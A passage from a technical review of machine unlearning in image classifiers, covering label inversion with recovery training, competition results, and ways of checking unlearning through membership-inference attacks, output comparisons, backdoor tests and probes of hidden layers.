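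Their experiments also show how recovery affects the representations. They ran gradient ascent alone and then a version that alternated single epochs of ascent with single epochs of training on retained images. All figures below are linear-probe accuracies on test images. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped into 20 broad ones.

| Removed | Forgotten images: ascent | Forgotten images: with recovery | Forgotten images: retrained | Other images: ascent | Other images: with recovery | Other images: retrained |
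|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A CIFAR-10 class | 66.8% | 75.8% | 65.4% | 90.2% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| A Tiny-ImageNet class | 29.6% | 37.2% | 24.0% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| Part of a CIFAR-20 class | 53.4% | 57.6% | 49.2% | 80.6% | 81.7% | 81.7% |

The recovery step raised accuracy on the other images by about one percentage point, but it also raised the share of forgotten images that the probe recognised by four to nine points. That share rose even when the retained images included none from the forgotten class, perhaps because other classes depend on some of the same features.

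A fourth experiment gave a similar result. Seo and colleagues added a visual pattern to some training images and gave those images a false label, so the network learned to give the false label whenever the pattern appeared. They then made the network unlearn these images. The pattern still triggered the false label 12.1% of the time after ascent and 24.5% after ascent with recovery, compared with 7.4% after retraining.

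These experiments used ascent rather than changed labels, and Seo and colleagues tuned the learning rates separately for each method, so the size of the effect may differ for label inversion. But in all four experiments, recovery improved accuracy on other images and left more of the unwanted information in place. Even an operator with computing time to spare therefore has a reason to limit the number of recovery epochs.

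### Inverted labels with generated images

Hatua and colleagues tried to improve both steps by adding artificial images. They argued that the forget and retain sets are each smaller than the original training set, and generated images could make up for the missing data. They trained two generative adversarial networks (GANs), one on the 5,000 forgotten CIFAR-10 images and one on the 45,000 retained ones. A GAN trains a generator, which produces images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones.

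Generated images come without labels, so Hatua and colleagues labeled them with the original ResNet-18. They kept its labels for the generated retain images and inverted them for the generated forget images, using the same complement rule as for the real ones. They then fine-tuned the same ResNet-18 on the combined real and generated images. After 100 epochs of GAN training, the KL divergence between generated and real images was 0.122 for the forget set and 0.028 for the retain set. The forget-set generator, which had less training data, matched its real images less closely.

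"Machine Unlearning by Label Inversion" compares three ways of fine-tuning. The attack scores come from the membership inference test described earlier, where a score of 0.50 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover three kinds of classifier.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set only | 98.1% | 83.2% | 0.503–0.510 |
| Both sets, with inverted forget labels | 97.5% | 86.1% | 0.531–0.533 |
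| Both sets plus generated images | 97.7% | 86.1% | 0.503–0.508 |

Inverting the labels raised test accuracy by 2.9 points over fine-tuning on the retain set alone, which is surprising because wrong labels usually reduce accuracy. On 5,000 test images, the gap is about 145 more correct answers, too many to be explained by the choice of test images. But Hatua and colleagues report a single figure for each method, with no repeated runs, and omit the original network's test accuracy. Inversion may have improved the network, or fine-tuning on the retain set may have made it worse. The retain-only network had the highest retain accuracy and the lowest test accuracy, which suggests overfitting.

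The attack scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 0.53 means that the losses on forgotten and test images differ slightly, but it doesn't show which are higher. The network may still fit the forgotten images too well, or it may have learned the wrong labels and now fit the original labels too badly. Forget accuracy would help settle this, but the tables don't include it.

With generated images added, the network kept the higher test accuracy and matched the attack score of fine-tuning on the retain set alone. Hatua and colleagues added both kinds of generated image at once, so it isn't clear which kind helped. They acknowledge that GANs can be unstable and slow to train. One of the generators also learns directly from the images the owner has to delete and may be able to reproduce some of them, so the owner would have to delete that generator too.

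The paper's text is a better guide to repeating the experiment than its printed algorithm. The text describes training on the forget images with inverted labels and then on the retain images with correct ones. In the algorithm, both training lines use the forget set, $F$, and the second also uses a generated set, $D_{rf}$, that appears nowhere else. Run as printed, the algorithm would never train the network on the real retain set and would train it on the forget images twice per epoch. The second line was probably meant to use the retain set, $R$, and its generated images, $D_{sr}$. The algorithm also inverts labels only for the generated forget images, whereas the text describes inverting them for the real ones too.

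### Joint, alternating and two-phase training

Instead of taking turns, an operator can draw a batch from each set, add the two losses and make a single update:

$$L=\lambda_f L_f+\lambda_r L_r$$

The weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ then control the balance between forgetting and recovery. Mirlach and colleagues use this approach in their method, ReGUn. Its target for the forgotten images is the original network's average output on held-out images with the same mix of classes. After removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the network classified 96.7% of the forget set correctly, compared with 94.3% for the retrained network. Its test accuracy was 90.6%, about three points below the retrained network's.

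Joint training also changes how often the network trains on each image. If every update combines 128 images from each set, the network trains on each of the 5,000 forgotten images about nine times during one pass over the 45,000 retained images. The separate passes in the basic procedure use each forgotten image once.

SCRUB trains a network to move its outputs away from the original network's on the forget set and keep them close on the retain set. Kurmanji and colleagues first combined both goals in a joint loss, but training oscillated, so they alternated whole epochs on the two sets and finished with extra epochs on the retain set. To forget one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet, they used two forget epochs and three retain epochs. They also reduced the learning rate tenfold during training, which they call crucial for controlling the oscillation.

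*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports a similar schedule for SCRUB, with forgetting only in the first 200 of 1,000 steps. The original learning rate still caused instability and had to be lowered to 0.0025.

The case for alternating forget and recovery steps is weaker with label inversion than with SCRUB. SCRUB's forget loss has no lower limit, so it can keep conflicting with the retain loss. With label inversion, both losses are ordinary cross-entropy, and a large network can fit the wrong labels on the forget set and the correct labels on the retain set at the same time. Joint training should therefore be able to converge, but the resulting network has memorised the wrong labels. Alternating for long enough can produce the same result.

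Seo and colleagues also alternate by epoch, because they expect a joint loss to cause interference. Their forget phase has two parts. The first moves the representations of forgotten images into directions that the retained images already use. The second trains the network towards its own output with the forgotten class removed. If the network gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the first class is the one to forget, the target is 0, 0.80 and 0.20. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe then recognised 66.4% of the forgotten class, close to the retrained network's 65.4%. Seo and colleagues tested the method without each part and found that both helped. They kept the alternation in all these tests, so the results don't show whether it helped too.

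Song and colleagues came closer to testing this. They compared an erasing phase that included retained images with one that used only the synthetic images, and followed both with the same recovery phase. Forget accuracy was zero either way, but on CIFAR-10 retain accuracy was 87.5% with retained images in the erasing phase and 60.8% without them. The gap was just as large on the other two datasets.

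This is a good reason to mix some retained images into the forget step when few are available for recovery. The benefit might be smaller for an operator with the full retain set, who could probably repair more of the damage afterwards. The comparison also involved synthetic images and a whole class, so it doesn't show whether mixing helps with relabelled photographs.

UNSIR, which Tarun and colleagues introduced in 2023, also damages the network and then repairs it. The impair phase trains on noise designed to disrupt the forgotten class, and the repair phase trains on retained data. In Song and colleagues' tests, UNSIR removed a CIFAR-10 class in 27 seconds, while retraining took about three hours. With 5% of the original data, forget accuracy fell to zero and retain accuracy was 84%. But a plot of the network's representations still showed the forgotten class as a separate cluster.

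### The 2023 unlearning competition

The largest comparison of such schedules came from a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in which more than 1,100 teams took part. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and analyses seven of the top entries. Teams had to remove the influence of about 2% of the training images from a ResNet-18 that estimated people's age group from photographs of their faces. They had no access to the network or the photographs, and instead submitted code for the organisers to run. Each method could take no more than roughly a fifth of the time needed for retraining. The score combined accuracy with a measure of how closely the unlearned networks' outputs on each forgotten image matched those of retrained networks.

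Most of the leading entries had an erasing phase followed by a repair phase. Several erased by resetting some weights to random values or adding noise to them. One entry, Sebastian, removed 99% of the weights. It had the best forgetting score but lost the most when scores were adjusted for accuracy. None of the seven assigned random wrong labels.

Fanchuan was the entry closest to label inversion. It began with one pass over the forget set that moved each prediction towards equal probabilities for every class, which amounts to training on a soft label. It then ran eight rounds, each with an epoch that pushed the network's outputs on forgotten images away from its outputs on retained ones, followed by an epoch of ordinary training on the retain set.

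Triantafillou and colleagues also tested random relabelling, adding a recovery phase to make it comparable. On the face images, several competition entries did better than the existing methods. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, random relabelling outperformed some of the top entries after light tuning, which meant trying three values for each of three settings. The two-step procedure can therefore be competitive when its settings are good. But the score required retrained models, so an owner who can't retrain would have to find those settings another way.

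### When to stop

The right number of epochs for label inversion differs between tasks, so a fixed number is a poor rule. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuning on random labels brought forget accuracy close to the correct value after five epochs, but to 0% after twenty. The operator should save the weights after every recovery step and choose among them. Measurements taken right after a forget step are misleading because the recovery step can reverse many of the changed answers.

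Kurmanji and colleagues stop SCRUB once the error on the forget set has risen without harming accuracy on the retain set. This stopping rule suits an owner who wants the model to stop giving the old answers, for example because the labels reflect a harmful bias. It is less suitable for privacy because it sets no upper limit on the error and can therefore lead to over-forgetting.

They therefore added a procedure called rewinding, which looks for a suitable stopping point afterwards:

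1. Collect validation images with the same mix of classes as the forget set.
2. Run the unlearning method to the end, saving the weights after each epoch.
3. Measure the final network's error on the validation images.
4. Go back to the saved network whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The reasoning is that the final network has forgotten as much as it will, so any validation images it still gets right must be ones it can recognise from the retained data. In their experiments, rewinding greatly improved the defence against membership inference. Rewinding can fail if training ends before any saved network reaches the required error. With label inversion, it could also choose a network that has forgotten too much, because the forget step may damage accuracy on new images and make the validation error too high.

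When the forget set is random, the original network's test accuracy avoids this second problem because it is measured before the damage. It is a good guide to the retrained network's forget accuracy if the forget set is small. In Mirlach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the two were within 0.1 points of each other when they removed 1% or 10% of the images. When they removed half, the original network's test accuracy was 94.2%, but the retrained network classified only 90.9% of the forget set correctly because it had far less training data.

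The guide also fails when the forget set differs from the test set. In the NeurIPS competition, the original network had a test accuracy of 96.4%, while the retrained networks classified only 85.6% of the forget set correctly. The forget set covered only two of the ten age groups, and it contained every training image of the people in it, so the retrained networks had not trained on any photographs of them. Suitable validation images for a request like this would show people of the same ages who were not in the training data.

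Triantafillou and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set alone left forget accuracy at 93.6% in this task, eight points too high. To lower it, the operator might forget more, by adding a second pass over the forget set or using smaller forget batches, or recover less, by training on fewer retained images. If forget accuracy is well below the target, it is better to return to an earlier set of weights and continue with a lower learning rate for the forget step. Extra recovery would also raise forget accuracy, but partly by bringing back the memorised answers.

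Overall accuracy can hide damage to images that resemble the forgotten ones, so the operator should also check accuracy on new images from the affected classes. If accuracy has dropped only for those classes, the forget step was probably too strong, and mixing in some of their retained images may help. If retain accuracy is back near 100% but test accuracy is still low, further recovery is unlikely to help, because the network already fits the images it is training on. Large swings in accuracy between epochs usually mean that the learning rates are too high.

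## Checking the outputs of the unlearned model

After fine-tuning, the owner needs to know how closely the network's outputs match those of a retrained network. A clear difference on any check proves that the two networks behave differently, but a match rules out only the differences that the check can detect. Comparing accuracy detects the fewest differences, membership inference detects more, and comparing the full spread of outputs on each image detects the most.

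### Accuracy on the three sets

The operator should measure accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and compare each figure with the retrained network's. *Deep Unlearn* combines the three comparisons into one number:

$$\left|\frac{A_r}{A_r^*}-1\right|+\left|\frac{A_f}{A_f^*}-1\right|+\left|\frac{A_t}{A_t^*}-1\right|$$

$A_r$, $A_f$ and $A_t$ are the unlearned network's accuracies on the retain, forget and test sets, and the starred symbols are the retrained network's accuracies. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the original network's deviation was 0.85. Almost all of this came from the forget set, where the original network labelled 98% of the images correctly and the retrained network labelled 55% correctly. Random relabelling reduced the deviation to 0.06.

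All three terms matter because a network can reach the right accuracy on the forget set by getting worse at everything. This happened when Yang and colleagues tested flipped labels on handwritten digits.

Even when removing a whole class, the operator should measure the target forget accuracy instead of assuming it is zero. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed single classes from four datasets. On three of them, the retrained networks almost never gave the removed class's label. On MNIST, they still gave it to 28% of the removed images, probably because training on the other nine digits lowers the missing digit's logit only for images that resemble those nine. Relabelling brought forget accuracy to 0% on all four datasets, which on MNIST is below the 28% from retraining.

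A match on all three accuracies means only that the two networks get the same number of images right. If each mislabels 300 of 5,000 forgotten images, they could disagree on as many as 600. Counting disagreements image by image would be a better check and takes little extra work. Two retrained networks with different random starts also disagree on some images, so their rate of disagreement is the target.

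### One attack for all images

Membership inference also uses the network's confidence. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe it as a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker receives an image from the forget set or one that the network never trained on. The attacker then has to say which it is, and would be right half the time by guessing.

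The simplest version applies a single loss-based classifier to every image. *Deep Unlearn* takes equal numbers of forgotten and unseen images, computes each image's loss on its original label, and fits a logistic regression to predict the image's group from that loss. It fits the regression on nine tenths of the images and tests it on the rest, repeating until every image has been tested once. Hatua and colleagues' scores come from a similar comparison of losses.

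In 2020, Graves and colleagues proposed relabelling as a method and tested it with a more elaborate attack of this kind. They trained 16 networks of their own on CIFAR-100 and recorded which images each one had seen. For each class, they then trained a classifier to tell training images from other images by the probabilities the networks gave them. The attack recognised 97% of the chosen training images (its recall) before unlearning and none after one epoch of relabelling.

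This was early evidence for relabelling, but a comparison in the same experiment weakens it. When Graves and colleagues continued training the network without the chosen images, recall fell to 9% after one epoch and to zero after three. Most of the drop therefore did not require changing labels. They call this baseline "naive retraining", but it starts from the trained network, so the experiment includes no model retrained from scratch. They also caution that such attacks do not measure how much information a network has kept.

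A recall of zero is also suspicious. Attacks of this kind mistake some unseen images for training images, so a retrained network would probably have scored above zero. Suppose a network typically gives unseen cats a probability of 0.8 for "cat" (a loss of 0.22), and relabelling has reduced that probability to 0.001 for the forgotten cats (a loss of 6.9). An attacker who takes high confidence as the sign of a training image will miss every forgotten cat, but one who looks for abnormally low confidence will find them all. The attack should score about the same on the unlearned model as on a retrained network, and a score far above or below that is a failure.

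### Relabelling in a benchmark of 18 methods

*Deep Unlearn* tested relabelling on nine combinations of dataset and network, with a new label drawn from all the classes at every epoch. The forget set was always a random tenth of the training images. The table shows the ResNet-18 results, averaged over ten original networks. The attack column gives the share of forgotten and test images that the simple attack classified correctly.

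| Dataset | Forget accuracy: original | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: relabelled | Test accuracy: retrained | Test accuracy: relabelled | Attack: original | Attack: relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 87% | 93% | 87% | 84% | 55% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 52% | 73% | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 93% | 97% | 92% | 92% | 56% | 51% |
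| UTKFace (age groups) | 100% | 75% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 69% | 51% |

Of the 18 methods, relabelling ranked joint ninth for matching the retrained network's accuracies and ninth for resisting the attack. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone ranked joint first for matching those accuracies and also ranked higher than relabelling against the attack. Changing the labels therefore showed no advantage on these two checks for random forget sets.

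The benchmark also shows relabelling under favourable conditions. For each method, the researchers tried 300 combinations of settings and chose the one that came closest to the retrained network while resisting the attack. An owner without a retrained network can't choose settings this way.

The attack results look better than they should. On CIFAR-10, the relabelled network labelled 93% of the forgotten images correctly but only 84% of the test images. An attacker who ignored confidence and guessed "forgotten" whenever the network was right would succeed $(0.93+0.16)/2\approx 54.5\%$ of the time. That is nearly as often as the attack succeeded on the original network, yet the reported attack on the relabelled network did no better than chance.

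A likely reason is that logistic regression applies a single cut-off to the loss, so it can treat either low or high losses as the sign of a forgotten image, but not losses in between. After relabelling, the model may still classify many forgotten images correctly but with little confidence. Their losses would then lie between the very low losses of confidently correct answers and the high losses of mistakes.

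The CIFAR-10 result also shows why the attack should first be run on the original network. The attack was right only 55% of the time before unlearning, which is already close to chance, so passing it afterwards is weak evidence of unlearning. On CIFAR-100 the attack started at 73%, so the drop to chance is more informative.

Results for individual images also need the retrained network as a control. On CIFAR-100, the simple attack classified 10% of the forget set as training images in all ten retrained networks, although none of these networks had trained on those images. Random guessing would do this for about one image in a thousand. Presumably these are easy images that any network fits well, so an attack that relies on low loss always mistakes them for training images.

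### A separate attack for each image

Because some images are easier than others for every network, an attacker does better by judging each image against its own normal range. Take 100 forgotten images and score each by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the original label. Scores of 3, 1 and −1 correspond to probabilities of about 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose each image's score varies from one training run to the next along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and has the following averages:

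| Images | Number | Average score, never trained on | Average score, after unlearning | Accuracy of the best attack on that image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy images, pushed too far | 10 | 3 | −1 | 97.7% |
| Hard images, still memorised | 10 | −1 | 3 | 97.7% |
| Correctly unlearned images | 80 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

As a group, the forgotten images have exactly the same spread of scores as unseen images of the same kinds, because the ten easy images now have the scores of the ten hard ones and vice versa. Forget accuracy also matches, and an attack that applies one rule to every score is right 50% of the time. But an attacker who knows each image's normal range of scores can identify those 20 images almost every time. That attack is right 59.5% of the time across all 100 images, which understates the risk to the 20.

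The pattern is plausible for relabelling, which in Zhao and colleagues' tests reduced accuracy too much on the least memorised CIFAR-10 images and too little on the most memorised CIFAR-100 images.

The attack U-LiRA, an unlearning version of the likelihood ratio attack, works this way. For each image, the attacker does the following:

1. Train many networks on data that include the image, and make each of them unlearn it.
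2. Train many other networks on data that exclude it.
3. Record the image's score in every network, and fit one normal curve to each group of scores.
4. Find the image's score $s$ in the network under attack, and compare the height of the two curves at that point.

If $N_f$ is the curve for networks that unlearned the image and $N_u$ the curve for networks that never saw it, the estimated probability that the network under attack once trained on the image is

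$$\frac{N_f(s)}{N_f(s)+N_u(s)}$$

For an easy image with a score of −1 in the example, the result is 0.9997. Perfect unlearning would make the curves identical, so the result would be one half for every image.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They removed 40 different sets of 200 dog photographs from each network, one set at a time, which produced 10,240 unlearned networks. They used half of these to fit the curves and the other half as targets. For every photograph, they fitted each of the two curves to 128 networks.

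Without unlearning, both U-LiRA and a simple attack were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the simple attack fell below 55%, which would normally count as successful unlearning, but U-LiRA remained considerably stronger. Some photographs became harder to identify after unlearning, while others became easier. Relabelling was not among the methods tested, but the gap between the two attacks is reason to distrust relabelling's good scores against the simple attack. *Deep Unlearn* also ran U-LiRA on its leading methods, and two resisted it. One resets selected weights and the other transposes the network's image filters. Neither changes any labels.

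Hayes and colleagues also found that the two best methods made more than half of the retained images easier to identify as training data, which reduces privacy for people who had not asked for deletion. Extra training on the retain set could cause this by making the network more confident about those images. If so, the recovery step in label inversion carries the same risk, and an owner should also run the attack on some retained images.

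U-LiRA assumes a powerful attacker, who knows the training and unlearning procedures and can draw on similar data. Few real attackers could do this, but it is a sensible assumption for a test, because a weak attack can fail for reasons unrelated to unlearning. Even so, passing U-LiRA is not a guarantee. A guarantee has to cover every possible attack, as in this definition, which Georgiev and colleagues use:

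$$\Pr[U\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[R\in O]+\delta,\qquad \Pr[R\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in O]+\delta$$

$U$ is the unlearned network, $R$ is the retrained one, and $O$ is any set of possible networks. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, no attacker could correctly tell $U$ from $R$ more than 52.5% of the time. Random relabelling of an ordinary deep network has no such bound, so the owner's only evidence of unlearning is that the attacks tried so far have failed.

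### A different target for every image

U-LiRA misses damage that unlearning does to all images alike. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, the networks that had never seen a given image had still unlearned other images, so this damage appears in both curves and cancels out. Georgiev and colleagues point out that an unlearning method could turn the network into a random classifier and still pass, since the network would treat forgotten and unseen images identically.

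They therefore compare the unlearned networks directly with retrained ones. Their measure, the KL divergence of margins (KLoM), uses the margin, which is how far the score for the correct class exceeds the scores for the others. The quantity $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ from the example is one such margin. For an image $x$ with margin $m_x$,

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(m_x\mid\text{retrained})\,\big\|\,P(m_x\mid\text{unlearned})\big)$$

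The probabilities are taken over repeated training runs, and Georgiev and colleagues used 100 retrained and 100 unlearned networks. A divergence of zero means that the margins have the same distribution in both sets of networks. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between their means. In the example, it is 8 for each of the 20 exposed images and 0 for the other 80, so the average over all 100 images is 1.6, but the 95th percentile is 8. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile separately for forgotten, retained and unseen images, and the average of the three. On this measure, earlier methods such as gradient ascent and SCRUB often did worse overall than leaving the original network unchanged.

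Low values throughout are the strongest evidence available from outputs alone, though only for the images tested. They show that the procedure usually produces the right margins, but they don't measure how probability is divided among the wrong classes, where an attacker might still find traces of the new labels.

This check requires training 100 original networks to be unlearned and 100 retrained networks for comparison. De Santana and Cordeiro measured 15 minutes per network on CIFAR-100, so each set would take about 25 hours. On their larger food dataset, the retrained networks alone would take about 29 days. An owner can't do this for each request, but could do it once on a smaller dataset to learn whether a particular recipe works.

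KLoM also exposes the "missing targets" problem, in which fine-tuning reaches the correct output for each forgotten image at a different time. In the three-class example, relabelling lowered the probability of the original label from 0.98 to 0.91 after one step, 0.34 after three and 0.11 after six. If a retrained network would give one image a probability of 0.91 and another 0.11, fine-tuning should stop after one step for the first image and after six for the second. Stopping after three steps gives both images the wrong probability, although the average looks reasonable.

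Georgiev and colleagues observed this with SCRUB on CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a normal curve to the retrained networks' outputs and tracked how well the unlearned networks' average output fitted that curve. For many forgotten images, the average output came close to the retrained networks' outputs and then moved past them, at different points in the run for different images. When they instead trained towards the retrained networks' outputs, the average output rarely moved away again after reaching them.

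Hayes and colleagues tried a simple method that gave each image its own stopping time, and it did not improve privacy. All images share the same weights, so an image's output can keep changing after the operator stops training on it if training continues on others.

### Slightly altered images

An unlearned network might match the retrained one on a forgotten photograph but not on close copies of it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, test for this by adding small random changes to each forgotten image. They then compute the ratio

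$$r(x)=\frac{\text{share of altered copies the unlearned network labels correctly}}{\text{share the retrained network labels correctly}}$$

If the unlearned network recognises 90 of 100 slightly altered copies of a forgotten image and the retrained network recognises 60, the ratio is 1.5. Hsu and colleagues call a ratio above 1 "residual knowledge". On CIFAR-10, with half of the aeroplane images as the forget set, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge under changes too small to notice.

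That figure needs a control. Two retrained networks also have different boundaries between classes, so one will recognise more copies of some images than the other does. Only the excess over that natural rate would be evidence of incomplete forgetting. The average ratio can also hide differences between images, since one image at 1.5 and another at 0.5 average to 1.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that two nearly indistinguishable networks disagree on an image or on some slightly altered version of it. The proof assumes that the networks agree on at most half of all possible inputs. The bound shrinks as $\delta$ does, so it is close to zero when the guarantee is strong enough. The result shows that a formal guarantee for a network doesn't automatically extend to slightly altered versions of each image, but not that large disagreements are common.

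Networks fine-tuned on the retain set alone kept high ratios, close to the original network's. Gradient ascent forgot too much, so its ratios were below 1 even on the unaltered images. Hsu and colleagues consider low ratios more tolerable than high ones. This is reasonable if the danger is that someone gets a face scanner to accept a slightly altered picture of a person who has withdrawn, but for membership inference, low ratios are as revealing as high ones.

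They did not test random relabelling. They remark that ascent can be seen as learning from randomised labels, but the two methods have different gradients and stopping behaviour, so the result for ascent doesn't apply to relabelling. A relabelled network could plausibly fail in either direction. If it has memorised a wrong label for one exact photograph, small changes to the photograph may bring the old answer back. If it has learned to avoid the original label for everything similar, the ratio will be too low.

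### Whether the model reveals which class is missing

When an owner removes a whole class, the removal itself may be sensitive. Zheng and colleagues tried to identify the missing class from the unlearned network alone. For each class, the attacker starts from random noise and adjusts the image to maximize the network's confidence in that class. An attacker who has the weights can do this by following the gradient, while one who can only query the network uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most successful images. A class whose best image still gets an unusually low probability is probably the missing one.

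Graves and colleagues had tried something similar on a network that had unlearned the digit 3. After one epoch of relabelling, their reconstructions no longer looked like a 3, and they judged by eye that the attack had failed. Zheng and colleagues' images look like noise for every class, but the network's confidence in them still reveals which class is missing.

The next table shows the average results over four datasets of ten classes each. The score is the share of classes that the attacker correctly identifies as removed or retained. The last column shows what an attacker would score by calling every class retained.

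| Attacker has | Classes removed | After relabelling | After retraining | No class called removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | 1 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 90% |
| The weights | 3 | 94.5% | 89.0% | 70% |
| Queries only | 1 | 77.4% | 78.5% | 90% |
| Queries only | 3 | 77.6% | 77.1% | 70% |

Zheng and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50%, which is too low when most classes are retained. By their definition of the score, the query-only attack on a single missing class did worse than guessing that every class was retained. The attacks that use the model's weights clearly work.

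Methods for identifying missing classes from a network's outputs work about equally well on retrained networks, so such a leak doesn't show that relabelling has failed. A retrained network never learns from the retain set to give the missing class a high probability, and this is visible in its outputs. The only sizeable difference is for three missing classes, where relabelling revealed more than retraining by 5.5 points. An owner who wants to hide which class is gone would have to do something other than imitate retraining, such as deleting that class's output. Anyone who knew the original list of classes could still tell that one was missing.

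### Poisoned training examples

With poisoning, the tester knows the forget set's influence in advance. The tester deliberately corrupts some training examples, trains the network, has it unlearn those examples and checks whether the effect they were designed to have remains. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning methods, uses two kinds of corruption. One gives some images wrong labels, which lowers overall accuracy. The other is a backdoor, a small patch that triggers a false label, like the visual pattern in Seo and colleagues' experiment.

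In *MUBox*, how well unlearning removed the effects of poisoning varied greatly with the type of poisoning and its settings. With 2,500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, a method called PGU kept its test accuracy, but with 5,000 it did not. Success on one kind of poison is therefore little evidence of success on another. The closest evidence for relabelling comes from de Santana and Cordeiro's tests on mislabelled data, where in most cases relabelling restored accuracy about as well as fine-tuning on the retain set. This shows that relabelling removed a harmful effect on average, which is a weaker result than removing each image's influence.

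To check whether a backdoor is gone, particularly after relabelling, the tester should measure both how often patched test images get the backdoor's target label and how often they get their correct labels. Suppose the patch makes the network output "ship", and the owner gives the patched images random labels. The network then learns that the patch predicts no class in particular. It may stop labelling a patched cat as a ship but label it as a frog or a truck instead, whereas a network that never saw the patch would still label it as a cat. Training on the patched images with their correct labels would teach the network to ignore the patch, provided the owner is still allowed to use the images.

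All of this assumes that the owner has found every poisoned image. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) considers the more realistic case in which some remain hidden. If 500 images carry the patch and the owner finds 100, a network retrained without those 100 still learns the backdoor from the other 400. The unlearned model should therefore be compared with a network trained on none of the 500, not with this retrained one, but only a tester who planted the poison can build that network. Relabelling tends to affect similar images, which could help here. The hidden images share the patch with the 100 relabelled ones, so the new labels may weaken the backdoor for them too, unless the network relearns it during the recovery step, whose data still include the 400.

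## Checking what remains inside the network

Testing a network's outputs cannot show that information is gone from its hidden layers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this with a construction that takes any network that passes every output test and adds the original network's features to its hidden layer, connected to the outputs by weights of zero. The outputs stay the same, but anyone who can read the hidden layer can recover whatever the original features revealed. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a network, so the proof doesn't show how often output tests miss retained information. Researchers have to measure the hidden layers to find out.

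### How the tests work

The most common test is to train a linear probe on the network's frozen representations, using the original labels, including those of the forgotten class. A high score means the representations still separate forgotten images from the rest. Seo and colleagues used this test to compare unlearned networks with retrained ones.

Probe scores are comparable only within a study, because they depend heavily on how the tester trains the probe. For a ResNet-18 retrained on CIFAR-10 without one class, Habbati and colleagues report that a probe recognised 92% of the missing class, while Seo and colleagues report 65%. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) report only 45% in *Erased, but Not Gone*, perhaps because they trained their probe for just ten epochs at a low learning rate.

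Another test needs only a few labelled examples and doesn't change the network's weights. The tester averages the representations of, say, five forgotten images and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average. Ha, Park and Yoon proposed this in 2025 as an attack on unlearned models and called it prototypical relearning.

This test is harder to pass than a linear probe, because it gives every feature equal weight. Suppose a network has two features. The first is always 1 for forgotten images and −1 for another class, while the second is spread evenly between −10 and 10 for both classes. A linear probe would learn to use the first feature and make no mistakes. If the five examples average 3 on the second feature and the other class averages 0, the nearest-average test recognises only the 46% of forgotten images whose second feature is above 0.83. A high score therefore shows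 that the class forms a compact group, but the class may still be recognisable when the score is low.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the representations of the same images in two networks. Let each row of $X$ be one image's representation in the first network, after subtracting the average over all the images, and let $Y$ be the same for the second network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}$$

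Each entry of $XX^\top$ is the inner product of two images' representations, so CKA measures whether the same pairs of images have similar representations in both networks. CKA is 1 if the inner products agree up to a constant factor, and rotating the representations doesn't change it. This is close to the sameness that Dolgova and colleagues' proof requires, except that CKA ignores overall scale, which affects further training.

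With a single feature, CKA is the squared correlation. If four images have the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 in one network and 1, 1, −1 and −1 in the other, CKA is 0.8. Adding 10 to all four values in one network doesn't change CKA, because centring removes the shift. CKA computed on the images of one class therefore measures how those images are arranged relative to each other, not how far the class lies from other classes.

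In a relearning test, the tester briefly trains the unlearned network again and measures how quickly the old answers return. The tester compares that speed with how quickly a retrained network learns the same answers for the first time, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean.

### What a retrained network still recognises

All these tests need a retrained network as a baseline, because a network can often recognise a class it has never seen. For example, features that a network learns to separate lions from tigers will also help to separate leopards from both. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 without certain classes and trained a linear probe on its features. The probe recognised 75.5% of test images from the missing classes, compared with 4.6% for an untrained network. Across 36 combinations of dataset, network and number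 of classes removed, the probe did better when the original network was more accurate.

A probe score of zero is therefore the wrong target for unlearning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose training several networks without the forgotten data, each from a different random start, and using the range of their probe scores as the target. A score above this range suggests that the unlearned network has kept information about the forgotten data, while a score below it suggests over-forgetting. They recommend testing every layer, since a method could leave information in an untested one.

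Using an untrained network as the baseline takes much less compute, but the baseline is too low. It measures how well a probe can do with random features and doesn't account for the features a network learns from the retained classes.

### Relabelling with and without selected weights

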